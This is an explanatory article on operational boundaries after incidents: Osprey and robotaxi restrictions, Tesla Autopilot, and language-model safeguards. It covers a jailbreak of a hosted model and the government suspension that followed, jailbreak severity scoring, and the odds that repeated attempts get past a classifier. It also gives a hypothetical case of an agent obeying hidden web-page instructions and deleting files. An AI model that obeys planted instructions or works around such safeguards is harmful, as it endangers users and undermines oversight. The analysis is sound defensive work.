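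The reasoning was that a gear with a serious flaw tends to fail early. The Air Current reported that the fleet had suffered 20 inclusion failures in about 800,000 flight hours, and that 90% of the failed gears had fewer hours than the threshold. That leaves about two failures above it. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that older gears are safer. If 90% of all flying had taken place below the threshold, gears on both sides would have failed at the same rate, but if only half had, the younger gears would have failed at nine times the rate of the older ones.

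Another Osprey restriction applies to old parts rather than new ones. In June 2022 five Marines died when the clutches in their aircraft slipped and re-engaged violently. Investigators did not know the root cause, but they saw that such events happened in aircraft whose clutch assemblies had flown more than 800 hours. The military ordered replacement at 800 hours, and Hurst said in 2025 that no further event had followed. Operators therefore had to be wary of new gearboxes and old clutches, and a general rule against old aircraft or against new parts would have been wrong for one of the two.

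Flight hours are a good boundary attribute because mechanics can check them in a log before take-off. They also let the military lift restrictions one aircraft at a time as it replaces parts. McDonald (2026), in *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*, reported that the Navy had lifted many of the limits on three Ospreys with improved gearboxes before they left on a carrier in March 2026.

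For the rest of the fleet, the restrictions have lasted much longer than planned. Officials first hoped to end them in mid-2025, but in 2026 they expected to do so by December 2027, according to Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* (2026). Even that date looks optimistic if every aircraft needs new gearboxes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026) reported that 12 gearboxes were being delivered a month. The US fleet has roughly 390 aircraft with two gearboxes each, so replacing them all at that rate would take about five and a half years. An operator that accepts a wide margin because a repair is coming soon should consider how the margin would affect its operations if the repair came years late.

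### Too narrow or too wide

A boundary drawn too closely around one incident may miss similar ones. After the crash off Japan, the Navy planned to make certain Osprey gears from purer steel, and in October 2024 it listed them as the pinion, bull and sun gears. The next month, an input idler helical gear, which was not on the list, failed in New Mexico. In February 2025 the Navy extended the plan to all the gears made from the same steel. This was a repair, but an operator can make the same mistake with a restriction, for instance by barring its cars only from the underpass where one stalled.

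Investigators can use a taxonomy to set the boundary, moving up one level at a time, from this underpass to all underpasses, then to any road that can flood, and asking at each level whether the mechanism still applies. Deep water will stall a car on a riverside road as easily as in an underpass, so the exclusion should cover both. It should not extend to all wet roads, because a thin film of water doesn't flood an engine bay or a battery compartment. If wet roads turn out to be dangerous for another reason, such as longer braking distances, that danger needs separate evidence and a separate limit.

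Excluding too much is the more comfortable mistake after a serious incident, since nobody can point to a crash that it caused. But passengers lose the service, and some will travel by more dangerous means. A broad exclusion may also fail to address related hazards. Rule C removed 15% of the robotaxi company's hours but did not address burst water mains.

### Language models have no agreed attributes

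These methods transfer best to AI systems with physical inputs. For instance, the European aviation regulator's definition of an ODD for machine-learning components suits a camera system that detects runways, because engineers can measure altitude, viewing angle and light. A language model receives text, and there is no agreed list of attributes for describing text as rainfall and road type describe driving conditions. Khlaaf's proposed categories for AI in general, such as application and users, describe the setting of a request better than its content.

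A more recent proposal, *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), starts from the field in which an organisation uses a model. It draws on a school of software design in which programmers build a program around the concepts and vocabulary of experts in the field. Developers would write down the field's technical, regulatory and institutional constraints and supply them to the AI system through a "domain interface". The constraints would guide and restrict the system's behaviour and give people a basis for evaluating it. This could help a hospital or a bank write down its boundary after an incident. It is less useful to a company that sells one model for thousands of purposes, and a model may still fail to follow the constraints it is given.

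The most practical attributes for a language model are probably outside the text. In another invented case, an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and then deletes a customer's files. "Don't read malicious pages" has the same defect as "stay out of floods". But the operator's logs show which tools the agent had and whether it had opened an outside page. The operator could revoke an agent's permission to delete files as soon as the agent reads anything from the open web. That would block some harmless deletions, much as a rain rule cancels trips on roads that never flood, but software can apply it without judging what any page means.

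Some failures leave no such option. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the difference between a safe and an unsafe request may lie entirely in the wording. The operator then needs a classifier, a second model that sorts requests by topic or intent, and the boundary is only as accurate as the classifier. A safety margin is also harder to define, because changing one word in a prompt can make it much more dangerous or make no difference, whereas rain of 11 mm an hour is only slightly worse than rain of 10 mm.

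A language model's provider can rerun an incident quickly, trying a thousand variations of a failed prompt in an afternoon to see which details matter, whereas a robotaxi company may wait months for another flooded underpass. But users can experiment too, and those who want a forbidden answer will look for phrasings just outside the rule. An hours-per-encounter table for a language model would therefore start to go out of date as soon as the operator acted on it.

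## Keeping vehicles inside the boundary

A rule about flooded underpasses takes effect only when software applies it to every trip. A robotaxi company can apply the rule when planning a route, when the weather or the hour changes, when the car's sensors detect an excluded condition, when the car asks a person for help, and finally when the car has to stop. Later checks catch some of what the earlier ones missed, but by then the car is closer to the hazard and has less time to respond.

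### Maps, clocks and weather

The most dependable method is to edit the map. The company marks the excluded roads as closed, and the route planner finds a way around them. The car only needs to track its own location, so it doesn't have to recognise anything.

Cars can still enter an excluded area after engineers change the map. Route planners usually choose between routes by score, so if engineers give an excluded road a high penalty instead of closing it, a car may take it when every alternative is long. Cars already driving need new routes when the map changes, and the company has to confirm that every car has received the change. The closure must also apply to empty cars, which drive between passengers and back to their depots.

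A central system can open and close zones on the map as conditions change. Time rules are easy to enforce because clocks are rarely wrong. Weather rules are harder to enforce because they depend on measurements taken away from where the vehicle is driving. When Waymo (2022) introduced its own weather map, it pointed out that weather stations are typically at airports and may not reflect conditions where its cars drive. One station near San Francisco Bay is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds, and can't observe anything below it.

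### Detection by the car itself

A car's own sensors can detect hazards that no map or gauge shows, but they have to do so early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 40 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 62 metres to stop. At 25 mph it needs about 26. A system that recognises standing water 40 metres ahead would therefore let the car stop gently at 25 mph, but at 40 mph the car would have to brake hard. Separate software controls how the car responds to a hazard, and it can fail even when detection works.

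The car's abilities can change during a trip, too, for example when a sensor breaks. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018) proposed that the car keep a working copy of its operational design domain (ODD) and shrink it as components fail, so that the car keeps as much of its function as it safely can. Suppose a car loses the sensor it relies on most in the dark. The software removes night driving from the working copy and compares what remains with the car's situation. At noon, the car can carry on and plan to be back before sunset. At midnight, it is already outside its reduced domain and has to stop somewhere safe.

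Colwell designed an architecture for this and implemented it as a proof of concept at the University of Waterloo, which was developing a research vehicle towards level 4 automation. At level 4, a car drives itself within its domain and needs no human ready to take over. The prototype is evidence that engineers can build such a system, but an operator can learn little from it about how often the system would choose correctly in daily service. Someone also has to determine in advance which conditions require each component.

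An operator could use the same mechanism after an incident to delete conditions from the working copy, even though nothing on the car has broken. The operator would have to make the deletion itself, because a car can shrink its own domain only for faults it can detect. A car whose software has always handled floods badly will report no fault.

### Remote assistance

When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can request help from a remote operator, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. This is useful in rare situations but works less well when a single event causes trouble for many cars at once.

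On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead lights that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

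A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes three minutes, so the assistants can handle 400 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every five hours, or 200 requests an hour in total, and hardly any car waits. In a storm each car asks about once an hour. After 15 minutes, roughly 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about 18 minutes. If the company had halved the fleet before the storm, about 13 cars would be waiting, each for about two minutes. Reducing the scale of the service can therefore shorten delays far more than proportionally.

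Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests, though it also removes some of the human checks the company had introduced as a precaution.

Too few assistants may not have been the only problem. Before Waymo published its account, Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, offered other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Smith also suspected that companies sort and assign requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others that day, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might have been trying to free a car that was still blocked by another.

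### The minimal risk condition

If everything else fails, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. It may be able to drive to a depot, turn into a car park, pull over at the kerb or stop in its lane. The better options usually take longer and need more of the car's abilities to be working.

Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 arguably fits better. Level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over, and an empty robotaxi has no one on board to do that.

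Other drivers can go around a single robotaxi that stops in a lane with its hazard lights on, but a whole fleet that does so during an emergency can block fire engines. An operator should therefore test its stopping procedure for many cars at once, including when the roadside itself is unsafe, as it often is in a flood.

### Recall 26E026

All these layers were involved when Waymo tried to keep its cars out of floodwater in 2026. In early April, one of its empty cars became stranded on a flooded street in San Antonio, Texas. On April 20, another drove into water and was lost in Salado Creek, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*.

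Waymo described the second incident in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be impassable, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The sensors had therefore worked, and the failure was in how the car responded. The filing describes the defect in general terms, saying that a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane. It gives no cause. One possible reason is that engineers had not wanted cars to stop in fast traffic for every large puddle.

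The same day, Waymo used weather controls and edited maps to narrow its fleet's "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. Waymo owned all the cars and had already applied the change, so none had to be taken to a garage.

The filing calls this restriction an interim remedy and states that a final one was still in development. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated May 11, marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it. The restriction reduced expected harm by reducing exposure to flooded roads, but it did not change the failure rate on them.

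Waymo also limited how severe an incident could be for a time by carrying no passengers in San Antonio. Pope (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that by mid-May the company's cars were driving themselves there again, still without riders. This removed the risk of a passenger drowning, but an empty car could still block a road or float into someone else.

### Atlanta, May 20

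One month after the San Antonio incident, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta, and another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, but the car reached the water before the agency had issued a flash flood alert, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio was already closed to passengers.

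Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. The other inputs didn't keep the fleet off the roads in time. The company also said that only one car needed recovery and that "a handful" were held up. Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the newspaper, was a passenger that day, and the AJC reported that a trip that should have taken 20 minutes took her two and a half hours.

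Her car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, until a remote agent reversed it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck a third time under a bridge, where it had chosen the deeper lane while other drivers were getting through on the left. This is one passenger's account, but it suggests a wider problem than the one in the recall. The San Antonio car detected the water but responded too weakly, whereas at least one car in Atlanta apparently didn't recognise the water in time and then drove into more of it while trying to stop safely.

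The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding that no weather rule covers, such as a broken water main. Waymo did not answer.

### San Francisco, November 18

Before the storm of November 18, Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced its San Francisco fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m., at least 40 minutes after cars first got into trouble.

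Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that at around 10:20, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger wrote that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, the fleet reduction was too small to prevent the kind of overload the company had experienced during the blackout.

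Unlike the San Antonio car, the car on Oak Street stopped before the water. This doesn't show whether Waymo had improved the software, because cars usually move more slowly on city streets. The restriction in the recall was also meant for higher-speed roads, so it may not have applied to Oak Street.

There is no clear public evidence that Waymo had filed a final remedy by then. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) wrote on November 30 about a new recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers compared its stopgap to the one for floods but didn't mention a permanent fix for either. Waymo does file finished remedies when it has them. For an earlier recall over freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists software changes that the company had made before it began returning to freeways. The simplest explanation is that the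 flood repair was still unfinished after seven months, but an amended report could have gone unnoticed.

### When the trigger comes after the hazard

The usual proxies for a flooded road, such as official warnings, rain gauges and forecasts, become available at different times. The operator needs to know the trigger's lead time, meaning how long before the hazard it arrives. In Atlanta the trigger arrived after the hazard. Even a trigger that arrives 20 minutes before the hazard is too late if the fleet needs an hour to clear the roads.

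Earlier triggers usually produce more false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a city has ten floods a year and a robotaxi company needs 60 minutes to get its cars off the streets.

| Trigger for suspending service | Floods signalled at any time | Floods signalled at least 60 minutes ahead | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official flash flood warning | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Heavy rain at local gauges | 9 | 6 | 15 |
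| Forecast of heavy rain the day before | 9 | 9 | 40 |

If the company relied on official warnings, it could truthfully report detecting 80% of floods, but it would clear the streets in time for only 30%. Moving from warnings to gauges would protect the fleet in three more floods but cause 11 more needless suspensions. Moving from gauges to forecasts would protect it in another three but cause 25 more needless suspensions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a flood does to a fleet still on the road.

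The company can also improve its results without a better trigger by getting its cars off the roads faster. If this took 20 minutes instead of 60, official warnings might come early enough for six floods instead of three, with no additional false alarms. The company could do this by keeping cars closer to their depots on wet days or by choosing parking places on high ground in advance.

An operator could also match its response to the strength of the signal. It might reduce the fleet and close the lowest roads on a forecast, stop new trips when gauges record heavy rain, and send every car to a parking place after an official warning. False alarms would cause little disruption at the first stage, when they are most common. Waymo's fleet reduction on November 18 fits this pattern, but the full pause came too late.

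Waymo has at times suspended service because of an official warning alone. It did so in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025, and *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) quoted a company notice citing a flash flood warning. Five days after the November flood, Waymo acted much further ahead of the weather. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company would stop service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, because of forecasts of severe storms and unusually high tides. City officials had also asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so Waymo probably lost less business than it would have in an ordinary week.

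Smith told TTNews in May that a pause was the right short-term response, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everybody else does. Pausing on earlier triggers keeps more cars out of the water, but it would make the service very unreliable in a city with a long rainy season.

### Domains left to the driver

A robotaxi company can enforce its own rules, but manufacturers of driver-assistance systems have often stated the domain in the owner's manual and left drivers to stay within it. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's manual said the steering function was meant for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

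In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The road had junctions, so it was outside the domain the manual specified for Autopilot. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told the board that such limits did not apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida in a very similar collision with a crossing lorry.

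Tesla's argument has some merit, since a supervising driver can see things that a map doesn't show, and a system that switches off abruptly at a boundary can be dangerous too. But drivers are unreliable at keeping the system inside its boundary, because many won't have read the manual, and if it works well on the wrong road for months, they have no reason to stop using it there. General Motors' Super Cruise instead works only on roads that the company has mapped and approved. A Tesla also has satellite positioning and a map, so the car could have made a similar check.

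In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger alerts and further checks on the driver. These measures made misuse harder, but they didn't confine the steering function to limited-access highways. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate.

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including the steering function as standard on new cars in North America and directed buyers to its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because that system is meant for city streets as well as highways, most of the old boundary no longer applies to it, and safety depends on the driver paying attention. Nine years after the NTSB's recommendation, a legal duty to enforce such a boundary was still a proposal in Congress.

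## Keeping language models and agents inside the boundary

The provider of a hosted model can stop any request before the model answers, but deciding which requests to stop is harder. The provider has no precise description of which uses fall inside the boundary, and it must infer who is asking, and why, from an account, an internet connection and some text.

### What a provider can observe

After an incident, a provider should choose a boundary that at least one of its tools can detect. The tools differ a good deal in what they reveal.

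| Tool | What the provider can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Access tiers and identity checks | Who opened the account, where they work, and the purpose they gave | Who is typing, or whether an approved user has lent or lost a password |
| Regional blocks | Where the connection, phone number and payment card appear to come from | Nationality, or the true location of someone who connects through a relay or a reseller |
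| Usage limits | How many requests an account makes and how long they are | What the requests are for, or whether one person holds several accounts |
| Classifiers | The wording of the request and the answer, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Whether the user has permission to test the system in question, or what the user does with the answer |
| Review of stored logs | Patterns across many requests over days or weeks | Anything the provider has agreed not to keep |

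Usage limits are the crudest of these controls, but enforcing them requires no judgement about content. In 2023, for example, Microsoft capped the number of turns in a Bing Chat conversation. Reviewing logs can reveal an attack that someone has split into many innocent-looking requests, though usually only after the model has answered some of them.

A provider can also route blocked requests to a weaker model. This makes mistaken blocks less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, but the provider needs a separate way to detect which requests to block.

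### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used all of these tools when it released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for the general public. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or run critical infrastructure. OpenAI had a similar tiered system, with unrestricted access only for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

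Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. SC Media reported that the cybersecurity check had two stages. A probe first screened the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and a second classifier made the final decision on anything the probe flagged.

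Anthropic later published the four categories into which the classifiers sort cybersecurity requests. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. "Low-risk dual use" falls in between and includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of it. Professionals do high-risk work every day, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either, so Anthropic said it expected to block such work until it could better limit access to known good users.

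Providers can create a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. Setting a low threshold blocks more of these requests but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected it to frustrate users.

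The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a margin blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. One threshold blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the others, or 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. A stricter threshold blocks 99% and 3%, or 99 harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones. The stricter threshold stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones, which is about 6,250 for each additional harmful request stopped.

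A margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock only a narrow set of requests. If those requests were in the margin, the answers are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor, and distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class. The margin offers less protection when the classifier completely misreads a request, since a dangerous request can then receive a very low score.

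### The cost and weakness of fallback

The difference between the two versions of the next release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives an idea of how much a margin reduces performance for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents. When the safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it, which probably explains much of the difference. The software developer paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the benchmark tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

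In Anthropic's attack tests, according to paddo, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. That is tolerable if the weaker model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the provider has to keep assessing the fallback model too, and can't choose one simply because it is older.

Anthropic used a different kind of limit against people who use Claude to develop competing models. At launch, the company said these safeguards would be invisible and would make Fable 5 less effective rather than switch to another model, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). An invisible limit gives attackers no signal to test against, but a legitimate user who triggers it by mistake gets worse answers, with no explanation and nothing to appeal.

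For all these models, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. This was unpopular with customers who had paid for a service that stored nothing. In September the company announced a system that would store the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure instead.

### The suspension of June 12

Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about Fable 5 on June 11, two days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White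 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

A regional block would have stopped connections from abroad, but it could not have identified foreign nationals inside the US, such as a Canadian in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using Fable 5.

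Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the government's order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Officials also held that the bypass had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced version, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). On that view, the only safeguard keeping the public from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release had failed within days. An official told Axios that the government treated other companies' jailbreaks differently because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

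Officials also objected to how the company had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be largely true if Anthropic was willing to work on a fix but not to take the model down while it did so.

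Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few simple, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that it had never promised the model would resist narrow ones. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. It complained that the government's letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

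The central disagreement was over how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing comparable in reply.

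Officials still had some reason to worry about what other techniques might unlock. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it. It also said that it prohibits access from China, but the ban's effectiveness depends on its regional block.

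A boundary based on nationality matched the risk poorly. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and almost all of the foreign nationals the order excluded had no interest in hacking.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, judged the first changes insufficient, so Anthropic made further changes. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap.

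Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic could enforce this boundary, unlike the previous one, because a provider can easily check whether an account belongs to a listed organisation. The government similarly asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

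The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

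A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the provider closed an account after ten blocked requests, the chance would fall to about 10%, but an attacker with ten accounts would be back at 63%. The classifier's protection therefore depends on whether the provider can notice repeated attempts and stop people from opening new accounts. The true figures could be worse, because real attempts aren't independent and attackers learn from failures.

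### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for rating the finding. Anthropic has since drafted one based on four criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
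| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works for | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

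The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, for example because there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is informational.

Because of that rule, the first criterion, capability gain, matters most. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero on it and gone no further. If officials were right that the finding gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it would have scored near the top on both capability gain and breadth. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known what to test first, and a few engineers could have run those tests over a weekend, though the scale itself would not have settled the argument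 in June.

Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it now scores zero. This makes sense from the point of view of an attacker choosing between tools, but it also means that one company's lax release lowers the score of jailbreaks of every other company's models. A provider could therefore find its limits harder to justify even if its own model hasn't changed.

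CNAS proposed four criteria. Three roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's draft. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or extended work by an agent, and Anthropic's draft does not score it separately. CNAS also links each level of severity to a response. As severity rises, the responses go from patching the jailbreak to correcting the safeguards more widely, admitting only verified users and finally cutting off public access.

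Any scale depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme for accepting reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement, but notes that it pays nothing and does not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

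### How far Anthropic relaxed the limits

Anthropic began to relax the limits within weeks, starting with biology. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions because it had not yet built a classifier that could tell a student's homework from weapons research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, got feedback from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In tests, biology requests went to the fallback model about 85% less often. Fable 5 would now interpret a patient's lab results, but it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model.

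Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity restrictions next, with the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because anyone could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get much the same help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release says that Opus 5, a less restricted model, already allowed vulnerability searches. Fable 5.1 still didn't write exploits, and the *System Card* says Anthropic kept a wider safety margin around the tasks it still blocked because the new model was better at hacking.

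Fable 5.2, released on November 9, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Combined with the earlier figures, these reductions would mean that Fable 5.2 blocks roughly a sixth as many cybersecurity requests and a tenth as many biology requests as Fable 5, but it is doubtful that the figures are comparable because Anthropic measured them in different ways.

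A fall in blocked requests shows only that the restriction has become less of a nuisance. A provider could achieve the same fall by raising the threshold and letting more harmful requests through. To rule this out, it would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and compare how many each missed. The biology announcement says that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for dangerous content, but it gives no miss rate. The evidence for Fable 5.1 is better, because two outside organisations and an automated system from the security company Gray Swan tested its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which leaves open how many less serious ones there were. Pogorelec reports the company's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

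Meanwhile, more people gained access through identity checks. Security and life-science professionals can apply to verification programmes for the less restricted Mythos models. Large business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining a programme, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Because the product restricts what the model is used for, Anthropic can be less strict about who uses it.

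### Limiting what an agent may do

An AI agent can cause serious harm without a malicious user or a forbidden topic, because it acts directly on files, accounts and databases. A classifier for dangerous subjects would not flag a request to tidy up old records. Operators therefore restrict agents mainly through permissions, which other software checks whenever the agent tries to act.

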